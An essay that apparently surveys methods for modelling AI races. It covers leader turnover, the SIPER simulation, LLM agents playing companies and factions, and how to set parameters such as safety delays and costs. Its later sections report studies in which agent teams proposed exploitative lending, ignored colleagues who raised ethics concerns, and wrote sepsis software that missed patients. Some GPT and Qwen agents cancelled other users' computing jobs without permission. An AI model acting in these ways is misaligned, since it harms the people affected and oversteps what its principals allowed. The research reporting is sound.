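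In this model, being able to remove leaders quickly makes cooperation more stable, even though it means more changes of leader. That would favour AI companies whose boards can dismiss the chief executive. But OpenAI's board had that right and could not make its decision last, so a rival should be careful about relying on a company's formal rules. Leader-specific punishment also requires rivals to know about the cheating, which is difficult if a company cuts safety work in secret. The successor must also be willing to change course, although the same investors may still want a fast release.

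### How rivals treat a new leader

A new leader may get a fresh start, but rivals may also test the leader's resolve. In *Same as the Old Boss* (2021), Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford call the resulting danger the turnover trap. A rival does not know how willing the new leader is to fight and could win large concessions from a weak one, so it applies pressure. The new leader fears that appearing weak will lead to further demands, and therefore acts more aggressively than an equally determined leader with an established reputation would. This behaviour on both sides makes war more likely, even though both would prefer to avoid it.

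Testing a new leader is worthwhile only if the leader's resolve is uncertain and the leader is likely to stay long enough for the answer to be useful. This helps to explain which changes were most dangerous in the researchers' data on disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* reports that disputes were more likely to escalate under two kinds of new leader:

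- democratic leaders from a different party than their predecessor
- autocrats with close ties to their predecessor's regime.

A new democratic leader from the same party as their predecessor is more predictable. An autocrat who has just overthrown a government may be too busy at home, or too likely to lose power, to be worth testing. The danger declines as both sides learn more about each other.

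This result is worrying for a race between the United States and China, because a new American president from the other party and a new Chinese leader from within the existing regime would both belong to the riskier groups. A model with a single turnover rate for both countries would not distinguish these changes from safer ones, such as an American president handing over to a member of the same party.

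In the forgiving version of the example, a modeller could have the rival test the successor by playing Unsafe for one round after each careless leader's brief tenure. Safe play then falls from 95% to about 90%. If the successor responds with Unsafe and the rival treats this as a new offence, the cycle of retaliation can start again. But the evidence concerns military disputes, and rivals may not test a new chief executive in the same way. For example, a competing company might recruit unhappy staff after a change of leader, which would reveal little about how the new leader would respond to a race.

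The political scientist Robert Schub argues that the prospect of a change of leader can sometimes make peace more likely. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) explains that the argument starts from the fact that peace also has drawbacks. A state may have reason to tolerate them for longer, instead of fighting now, if it expects a hostile leader to leave soon. Similarly, a developer might stay careful if it expected a reckless rival to replace its chief executive. This effect comes before the change of leader and the turnover trap comes after it, so both could occur in the same race. A model could include the first effect only if its agents plan ahead.

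*Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), a study of ancient China, proposes that a change of ruler might instead affect conflict because even strong rulers initially face constraints at home. A modeller would represent the turnover trap by changing what the rival believes about the new leader. To represent this theory, the modeller would limit what the new leader can do for a few rounds, for example by requiring the consent of officials whom the previous leader appointed.

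### Leaders who can lose office

In the examples above, leaders change at random. In the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Harold Guetzkow and colleagues at Northwestern University described in a 1963 book, a leader's survival in office depends on how satisfied their supporters are. People play the leaders of imaginary countries, and formulas determine the results of their decisions. Stuart Bremer's *National and International Systems* (1970) replaced the human players with computer rules in a program called SIPER (Simulated International Processer).

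Leaders in both versions divide their country's resources between consumption, investment and military force. Their supporters, whom Guetzkow and colleagues called validators, care about living standards and their alliance's strength compared with other countries. The two concerns have equal weight in a satisfaction score, VSm, which runs from 1 to 10. The richer a country gets, the more its consumption must rise to improve the score.

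The model also gives each country a level of decision latitude, DL, which measures how far its leaders can ignore the validators. In SIPER this rises by one, falls by one or stays the same in each period, with equal probability. The probability of holding office is

POH = 0.01 × (11 − DL) × VSm + 0.1 × (DL − 1).

This gives the following results:

| Decision latitude | Probability of holding office, satisfaction 7 | Probability of holding office, satisfaction 3 |
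|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 82% | 58% |
| 9 | 94% | 86% |

A revolution becomes possible if satisfaction falls below a threshold. Greater decision latitude protects unpopular leaders from losing office in the ordinary way but makes a revolution more likely. A revolution is less likely when leaders keep more of their military force for internal control, up to a limit of 30%. It destroys 20% of the country's productive resources and removes the forces used for internal control. Satisfaction gets a bonus of two points in the next period and one in the period after.

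SIPER's leaders try to stay in power. They set a target for their probability of holding office and adjust it according to their own past results and those of a country with similar resources. They raise the target more readily after success than they lower it after failure. If they miss the target, they put more resources into consumption. Suppose leaders want a 90% chance of holding office but have only 70%, and consumption takes up 80% of resources. The basic rule raises consumption by

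0.25 × (0.9 − 0.7) × 80 = 4 percentage points.

Leaders can add more if a revolution is likely. They also have targets for economic growth and national security, which compete for the same resources.

Fear of losing office can change a leader's policy even if the leader is never removed. In an AI company, a chief executive with impatient investors might shorten safety testing to keep their support, while one whose board is worried about an accident might test more carefully. A model that included only actual dismissals would miss both effects.

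SIPER is less useful for modelling what happens after a leader falls. The consequences that Bremer lists for a revolution do not include new goals or a new way of making decisions, so a modeller interested in changing leaders would have to add these.

A single satisfaction score would also have described OpenAI badly in November 2023, when four directors wanted Altman gone and many employees wanted him back. Averaging the two groups' satisfaction might make him look fairly secure, but would not explain why he was dismissed on a Friday and returned the following Tuesday. A better model would score the groups separately and give them different powers, so that directors could dismiss the leader and employees could threaten to leave.

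### How well the early simulations matched real countries

Bremer used SIPER to simulate 24 worlds with five countries each. Six sets of starting conditions came from earlier games with human players, and Bremer ran each with four combinations of rules for forecasting and trade. The evaluation compared how three characteristics (size, economic development and political accountability) were related to 14 kinds of behaviour, such as defence spending and diplomatic conflict, in the simulated countries and in 41 real ones. SIPER matched about two thirds of the real relationships, while the version with human players matched just under half.

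For behaviour related to political stability, SIPER matched 11 of 15 relationships and the human version matched eight. Only one of the two versions matched in five cases, and SIPER was that version in four of them. If each version were equally likely to be the one that matched, SIPER would get at least four of the five 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that SIPER's rules represented political stability better than people did.

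The comparison also depended on the number of simulated countries. Bremer counted a match when a correlation was significantly positive in both the real and the simulated data, significantly negative in both, or not significant in either. The SIPER sample had 120 countries, while the human version had 30. A correlation of the same size could therefore be significant for SIPER but not for the human version, which might raise or lower SIPER's score.

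**The evaluation did not test whether leaders lost office at realistic rates.** Bremer measured stability in the simulation by the probability of holding office, but compared it with an index of civil strife in real countries. A prime minister can lose an election without riots, and a dictator can stay in power through years of unrest. The results provide little support for using the office-holding formula to predict when an AI company or a government will change its leader.

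SIPER was also better at reproducing long trends than short-term changes. When Bremer treated one simulated period as one year, the simulated countries changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years. Treating each period as a decade gave a better match, but a decade is far too long a step for modelling a five-day boardroom crisis or even a four-year presidential term.

Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, criticised how researchers had judged the validity of these simulations. They often treated a simulation as better if it gave similar results every time or reproduced a known event, as in an attempt to simulate the outbreak of the First World War. But if the real event had only a 30% chance of happening, a simulation that produced it every time would be wrong. Similarly, a model of OpenAI that always brought Altman back might be worse than one that did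 so in only some runs.

Stuart Thorson also objected that the simulation's variables combined so many things that it was hard to say what they corresponded to in a real country. Such a model could produce the right outputs through the wrong process, which matters if a government wants to use it to choose a policy. Thorson still considered the project a success because of the research it had made possible.

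Another of Thorson's criticisms applies to AI race models that start with unitary actors. Experience with a different large simulation had suggested that it was too late to split up broad variables once a complex model was complete. A researcher who might later want to study a conflict between a chief executive and a safety team would be wise to give each separate goals and powers from the beginning.

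## Using language models as the actors

In the models described so far, the modeller had to specify how each actor decides. A modeller can instead describe the situation in words and ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, what the actor does next. An LLM agent is an LLM prompted to play a company, a state, or a person or faction inside one. Dividing a company this way takes little effort, because one prompt can describe the safety team and another the product team, but interpreting the results is much harder.

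### What a prompt can replace

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) explains the appeal of using language models as actors with an example from emergency planning. Existing evacuation models can represent a building's layout and a crowd's movement, but they leave out communication, social ties, people's different roles and their different readings of the same procedure. One policymaker therefore called the simulated person a "blank human". The developers in the AI race game are blank in the same way, since disputes inside AI companies consist largely of communication between people with different roles.

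Researchers can also read an LLM agent's private reasoning alongside the messages it sends to others. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does this for strategic games between LLM agents. It does not claim that the agents behave like human decision-makers or states.

Using LLM agents doesn't free the modeller from making assumptions. The race still needs rules for speed, risk and prizes, and the modeller must also choose:

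- which language model to use, and which version of it
- how to word the prompt that explains the game
- whether to give each agent a persona, meaning a short description of the character it plays
- what each agent remembers and whom it can message
- whether another language model acts as a judge, which decides what happened or who did well.

*Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulates a technology firm in which three divisions write memos, a "red team" criticises them and a chief executive decides. In each run, a single language model played all the personas and the judges, so it produced every side of the disagreement between divisions and also marked the result. In one of the four runs, a technical fault stopped new agents from starting for about half an hour. The human operator wrote the board's decision instead, and the judge then penalised the firm for having no red team at that stage.

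### Whether the agent can follow the race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues published in August 2026, puts LLM agents into a version of the AI race game. The round payoffs are the ones given earlier for s = 1.5, but the prize is only 100. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins the prize. Only that company can suffer a setback, and the probability is p_r times the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe. A company that loses keeps what it earned from sales, no matter how often it played Unsafe.

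For companies that never change their action, these rules give the following expected totals:

| Own action | Rival's action | p_r = 0.1 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the lowest risk level, a company earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. At the other two risk levels, a company does best by matching its rival, and both do much better if both play Safe. An agent that understands the game should therefore respond to p_r.

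Pham and colleagues first tested whether a language model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 41 questions in several wordings and scored 685 answers.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Payoff from a single round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
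| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could reproduce the rules of the race but usually failed to track its current state. Showing it the result of the relevant calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%. A modeller who saw only its moves might not notice the problem, because "Safe" is a valid answer whether or not the model has correctly tracked who is ahead.

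**Relabeling the two actions also changed how the model played.** Pham and colleagues told the same race through eight stories and replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with P and Q. When P meant Safe, play differed between a story and a plain version of the game in six comparisons, by up to 34 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, the stories made no difference. The model had also failed a comprehension test for this version, getting only 12.5% of its state updates right, so its choices don't show how a player who understood the race would react to the stories. The researchers say they did not fully separate the effect of the letters from that of the order of the repetitions.

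This audit tested one small model, not the seven that Pham and colleagues compared with human players, and the best current models can keep a running total. The low scores are therefore a reason to run the same check on any model that plays a company, but they don't show that all language models lose track of the race. The labels are worth checking separately, because a model could do the arithmetic correctly and still be influenced by the word "Unsafe".

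### The choice of model can decide the result

The seven models, given no persona, played two-player races. In the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and human players in an earlier experiment averaged 56%. With the same rules and payoffs, a modeller would predict a mostly careful industry using GPT-5-nano and a mostly reckless one using a Gemini model.

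Picking the model closest to the human average would not solve this. GPT-5.4-nano comes within two points of it, but hardly reacts to how dangerous the race is:

| Player | Unsafe at p_r = 0.1 | Unsafe at p_r = 0.6 | Unsafe at p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

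Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This makes sense given the payoffs, but its average Unsafe rate of 33% doesn't show the change. Two models with similar averages can therefore respond very differently to a policy that raises the private risk of cutting corners.

The models also showed much less variety than people. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 760 players' opening rounds into recurring patterns. The program found 11 patterns, and about one player in eight fit none of them. People used all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Variety matters in a race because one reckless company can take the prize from several careful ones. If 10% of companies are reckless, a field of five has a 41% chance of including at least one. A simulation in which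 five copies of the same model all play the typical careful strategy would leave out that possibility.

In an earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of model could reverse the effect of a policy. They had three LLM agents play a regulator, a developer and a user. The user decides whether to trust an AI product, the developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them. In one version, with conditional trust, the user adopts the product only if the regulator has a good reputation.

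Conditional trust should encourage a regulator to enforce the rules if enforcement doesn't reduce its payoff too much. Suppose the developer complies and enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5. If the user always trusts, the regulator earns 4 by being lenient and 3.5 by enforcing the rules, so it has no reason to enforce them. If trust is conditional, leniency earns nothing and enforcement still earns 3.5. But if enforcement reduces the payoff by 5, the regulator earns −1 by enforcing the rules, and conditional trust isn't enough to make enforcement worthwhile.

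In single-round games, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o became more trusting and more compliant under conditional trust at both costs. Agents based on Mistral Large mostly stopped trusting, complying and enforcing at both costs. Each model's results therefore matched the theory at one cost and contradicted it at the other. A government that used only one model to assess whether to publish regulators' records could have reached either conclusion, depending on the model it chose.

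Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral agents fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing a group of people for an experiment. Both of their models are now old, but the results from Pham and colleagues suggest that newer models differ from each other just as much.

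### A persona is an instruction

A modeller who wants a cautious safety team and an ambitious product team will probably write those descriptions into the prompts. Pham and colleagues tested the effect of such descriptions with six personas, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, attitudes to risk measured before the game hardly predicted how they played.

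Personas also changed the relationship between a company's position in the race and its behaviour. These are GPT-5-nano's results in races of three to five companies:

| Persona | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% |

With no persona or a cautious one, companies in last place took more risks than leaders. With the other two personas, leaders took more. Pham and colleagues suspect that risk-taking put these leaders in front, because unsafe moves are faster and a company that keeps choosing them tends to take the lead. If so, the result doesn't show that being ahead makes ambitious companies reckless.

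With GPT-5.4-nano, a company's persona determined its choices almost regardless of its position in the race. Cautious companies played Unsafe in at most 3% of decisions, and risk-seeking ones in at least 99%, whether they were first or last. If this model played two factions with those personas, the modeller would fix both factions' votes by assigning the personas. The simulation would then only show which faction the internal decision rule favours, which the modeller could work out without a language model.

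The effect of a persona can also be hard to predict from its wording. Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a strict or lenient regulator, in the version with conditional trust and cheap enforcement. GPT-4o agents had mostly cooperated in this version without personalities, but adding one usually led to no trust, no compliance and no enforcement. The user sometimes trusted the product, but only when the prompt described the developer as cooperative or the user as willing to take risks. Even then, the developer tended not to comply and the regulator tended not to enforce the rules. The two language models gave similar results once personalities were added, which suggests that some of their earlier differences came from different default personalities.

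### Four companies inside two states

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May, describes a race in which companies can influence their own governments. It places Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Each language model plays the company that made it, so Claude plays Anthropic and GPT plays OpenAI.

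Companies and states hold three resources: computing power, capital and influence. They also have four values on scales from 0 to 100, which cover how far ahead they look, how open they are, how much risk they tolerate and how democratic they are. One turn represents a year and goes as follows:

1. Each state's supply of computing power grows, and scheduled events such as new tariffs take place.
2. The companies choose up to two actions each, without knowing what the others have chosen.
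3. A jury of three language models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) checks that the proposals follow the rules.
4. The actions take effect.
5. A second jury scores the state of the world and how well each company behaved.
6. A third jury adjusts the two states' values in response to the year's events.

A company can take seven actions: buy computing power, speed up the building of power grids and data centres, invest, increase its own influence, reduce a rival's, publish a narrative that shifts anyone's values, or lobby its government, which moves the state's values towards the company's. Companies can also send each other short messages.

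This is a useful step towards a divided state, because three American companies with different values can pull the same government in different directions. But no language model plays either government, neither government chooses actions, and each company is still a single decision-maker. To study the dispute between Congress and the White House over chip exports, a modeller would have to give the two branches separate powers and add a rule for how they reach a decision.

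The list of actions also contains no safety work. A company cannot delay a release or pay for more testing, and nothing in the rules makes a reckless company more likely to have an accident. Safety affects the simulation mainly through the juries' opinion of how a company behaved. Ghiberdic and Zoe L propose adding safety commitments that others can verify, which would bring the simulation closer to the AI race game.

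**The scoring formula had a large effect on how the companies behaved.** A company's overall score combines its resources with an alignment score from the jury:

overall score = w_fs × (0.34 × computing power + 0.33 × capital + 0.33 × influence) + w_as × alignment score.

Suppose a company can buy more chips and finish with 70 points for resources and 40 for alignment, or hold back and finish with 50 and 80. If resources have 80% of the weight, buying chips wins by 64 to 56. With equal weights, holding back wins by 65 to 55. Ghiberdic and Zoe L found in their runs that more weight on resources favoured buying computing power, while more weight on alignment favoured restraint and honest messages. The restraint is therefore evidence about real AI companies only if the weights reflect what those companies want.

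The starting values are also a problem. Ghiberdic and Zoe L obtained them by asking a language model, then adjusted some by hand. A state's value can change by at most five points per turn, and the runs lasted three turns, so a country that starts with a risk tolerance of 60 must finish between 45 and 75, whatever the companies do.

Some of the results may reflect the language models more than the companies they represent. DeepSeek's agent repeatedly made itself more open and democratic, although its assigned values favored the opposite. Claude improved its score the most, but it was also on the juries, while DeepSeek's model was not. Anthropic also trained Claude to behave well in conversation, not to model how Anthropic's managers respond to competition. Ghiberdic and Zoe L present the project as a proof of concept and plan longer runs with a proper statistical analysis.

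Their design drew on simulations of nuclear crises, which illustrate why this difference matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. If agents in a simulated AI race behaved the same way, the simulation might never produce a pause, even if the payoffs favoured one. Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

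### Replaying the OpenAI crisis

In *Wargames*, Johnson, Saatchi and colleagues (2024) at Fable Studio used LLM agents to simulate the five days of OpenAI's leadership crisis 20 times. The agents represented leading figures such as Sam Altman, Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, as well as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Each agent's goal was to control OpenAI or to be in the best possible position at the end.

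The agents took turns reviewing the situation, listing options and choosing one, such as calling another agent or building an alliance. The researchers could announce news to everyone or give private information to one agent. Another language model, the adjudicator, read the record after each round and named a winner, then named an overall winner at the end.

Altman returned to OpenAI in only four of the 20 runs, which the researchers took as a sign of how unlikely the real outcome had been. With so few runs, his share of returns over thousands of runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42% (a 95% confidence interval). This range accounts only for chance variation between runs, and it would describe the real crisis only if the simulation were an accurate copy of it.

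One reason to doubt the simulation's outcomes is that a language model, acting as adjudicator, chose the winner by judging who had played best, whereas Altman's real return depended on support from directors, employees and investors. In run 15 the adjudicator chose Amodei because he had been recruiting OpenAI's staff while the others competed for the top job. This might be a clever reading of the situation, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's board would have rehired Altman. Different instructions to the adjudicator could also have changed the winner, even if every agent had acted the same way.

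The agents' goal was also narrower than the motives of the people they represented. An agent that seeks control or the best position for itself may have little reason to act on a fear like Murati's that the company would fall apart. The simulation focused on leading figures, so it may have understated the pressure from ordinary employees.

The agents may also have been influenced by information about how the crisis ended. They relied partly on the language models' general knowledge, and models available in late 2024 had probably been trained on many accounts of the crisis. This could have made Altman's return more common, so it does not explain the low number. But it could also have made the agents imitate journalists' descriptions of these people. The full title of *Frontier Autolab*, which covers 50 years of technological change, uses the term "temporal leakage" for this kind of problem.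 The same problem affects a simulated executive in 1985 if the language model's training data included which technologies succeeded.

The agents in *Wargames* usually gathered information first, built alliances around the third day and rarely confronted each other directly. Informal networks mattered more than formal authority, and Greg Brockman's agent dealt with 78% of the main characters. These last two findings fit the board's failure to keep Altman out, but they would be more convincing if they also appeared in simulations of a fictional company whose story the models could not know. The researchers warn that errors accumulate in long runs because one agent's false statement can enter the record and mislead the others.

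### When several agents act less safely than one

Dividing a simulated company into factions means replacing one LLM agent with several. Recent work suggests that being in a team can change how safely agents act, even when they all have the same goal.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of these, the agents acted as consultants. For example, a bank asked how to make consumer lending more profitable, and its most profitable loans charged higher rates to customers with poor credit. A single agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target those customers and proposed a financial health programme. A team based on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans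 with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Judging from the teams' records, this seems to have happened partly because agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the whole plan. Also, when an agent raised an ethical concern, others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Outright refusals by single agents explain only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

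The effect depended on the language model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and a medical software task, but stayed the same size in a task about recommending news articles. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

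*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the two software tasks in more detail with five Claude models. In the medical task, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Catching enough cases in a test group of 100 required treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

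A team consisted of a manager and eight programmers. This table shows how the safety of the teams' programs compared with that of a single agent's:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower |

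The order was very different in the news task, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A modeller therefore can't measure the effect of teamwork on one task and subtract it from the results of another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Each programmer concentrated on one part of the program, so it might be that nobody tested the whole. An agent that noticed missed patients might leave the problem to others. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The study did not assign these behaviours at random, so it does not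 prove that they caused the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news task less well.

Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code.

Agents that act for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave between four and 16 researchers an agent each and made the agents share a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams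 of 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did.

### When the split itself changes the result

The shared budget in *Worse Together* resembles computing power that a safety team and a product team compete for. If LLM agents played those two teams, the safety team might end up with too little because the product team valued computing power more, as in the lobbying model discussed earlier. It might also end up with too little because its agent failed to ask for any, or because the product team's agent cancelled the safety team's jobs. The simulated company would cut safety work in all three cases, but only the first would reflect the incentives the modeller meant to study.

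**Adding a safety lead could also have a misleading effect.** If a simulated AI company made up of several LLM agents becomes more careful when one agent is given responsibility for safety, the improvement may come mostly from repairing a weakness of the team. This happened in the sepsis task. A safety lead on its own raised the share of cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team, averaged across the models, but a single agent with no safety lead did almost as well. Human organisations can suffer from the same weakness, so a researcher who concluded from the simulation that AI companies should appoint a safety lead might still be right. The size of the effect would be unreliable, however, because the weakness ranged from one point to 59 among Claude models doing the same task.

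A majority vote can change a simulated company's behaviour even when the voters have identical instructions. Suppose a single LLM agent playing a company chooses Unsafe in a random 10% of rounds. If three such agents vote independently, they choose Unsafe in only 2.8% of rounds. If the single agent chose Unsafe 60% of the time, voting would raise this to 65%. Voting makes the company more consistent by cancelling out some of the randomness, which a modeller could mistake for the moderating influence of a board.

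The calculation assumes that the three agents vary independently, but copies of one model may not. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups based on a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number in their prompts reduced this to 5.1, and giving each a different number raised it to 7.3. The different numbers hardly changed how often the agents requested one of the resources overall, but they spread those requests more evenly across the groups. Similarly, a small difference between factions' prompts might make them vote less alike, even if it had nothing to do with their interests.

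Researchers do not yet know whether a simulated chief executive would make better decisions if each executive adviser were a separate LLM agent. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which tests how language models perform as chief executives, leaves this question for future work.

A modeller who wants to study factions can start by splitting the company into agents with identical goals, information and powers. If this changes the company's behaviour, conflict between factions can't be the cause, because the agents have nothing to disagree about. The modeller can then give them different goals and measure any further change.

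## Setting the numbers: what can be measured and what is guessed

Whether written rules or language models make the decisions, a simulated race runs on numbers that the modeller has to supply. The basic AI race game needs nine:

| Number | Usual value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| c, cost of precautions per round | 1 | Company accounts |
| b, product market per round | 4 | Revenue |
| s, speed advantage | 1.5 | Length of safety delays |
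| B, prize | 10,000 | Share prices, very loosely |
| W, steps to the finish | 100 or 1 million | Forecasts of AI progress |
| p_r, private risk | Anything from 0 to 1 | Expert judgement, incidents |
| β, selection intensity | 0.1 | Experiments with people |
| Mutation rate | Close to 0 | Experiments with people |
| Z, number of developers | 100 | Counting them |

Some of these numbers matter only in combination. If a modeller doubles every payoff and halves β, developers copy each other exactly as before. For developers that never change their action, B and W enter the payoffs only as B/W. *To regulate or not* argues that modellers only need to know whether the finish is near or far, not the exact value of W. With the usual values, the prize per round equals the product market when W is 2,500, so a race is short when W is well below that figure and long when W is well above it. But nobody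 has defined what one step of real AI development is, so W remains a guess.

Dividing a developer into three factions adds three risk estimates and two free weights, since the three weights must sum to one. Two turnover rates could give the chance that a careless leader replaces a careful one and the reverse. That makes seven more numbers per developer, or 35 for a race between five. The true p_r also stays in the model, because all the factions may be wrong about it. If the factions also disagree about the value of the prize, each developer needs three more numbers.

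### How much time safety work takes

The speed advantage, s, is the easiest of the important numbers to connect to evidence, because companies sometimes announce delays. If a quick developer needs 26 weeks for a new generation of models and safety work adds six weeks, s is 32/26, or about 1.23.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to test o3 in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei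 wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

If each of these adds its full length to development, the speed advantages are:

| Time added | s if a quick generation takes 6 months | s if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 6 weeks | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 90 days | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The usual value of 1.5 is therefore possible, but it implies much longer delays than Anthropic has announced. Across the table, the risk above which Safe behaviour spreads changes only from 0.68 to 0.83, while the risk above which developers as a group do better by being careful changes from 0.04 to 0.50. So uncertainty about s matters more for deciding whether a rush is harmful than for predicting one.

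An announced delay may slow a company by less than its stated length. A company that postpones pretraining can use its computers for something else, and a 14-day wait on one use of a model leaves staff free to do other work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes waits of 10 to 90 days, during which developers could keep training the same model.

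The reports can also be ambiguous or incomplete. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a release, but the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is about pretraining, and the release could slip by more or less than six weeks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised security concerns, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, does not say for how long.

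### What caution costs and what winning is worth

Some of the game's payoffs look strange when converted into dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If Anthropic is one of two equal, careful developers and a round lasts one week, that weekly revenue corresponds to b/2 = 2 in the game. The usual c of 1 would then mean spending half of all revenue, about $650 million a week, on precautions.

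That looks far too high. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related work. Even at $5 million each per year, 100 employees would cost less than 1% of revenue. Existing safety staff and computing power would add to this, though probably not enough to reach half. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he gives no figures.

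The cost hardly matters when the prize is large. In a long race, however, two careful developers do better than two Unsafe ones when

b/2 − c > (1 − p_r) × b/2, which simplifies to p_r > c/(b/2).

The right-hand side is the share of a careful developer's revenue spent on precautions. With the usual values, it is 0.5. If the real share were 2%, the threshold would fall to 0.02, and the range in which caution spreads even though rushing pays better would shrink from 0.25–0.5 to 0.01–0.02. The advice that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races therefore depends heavily on a cost that company accounts could help measure.

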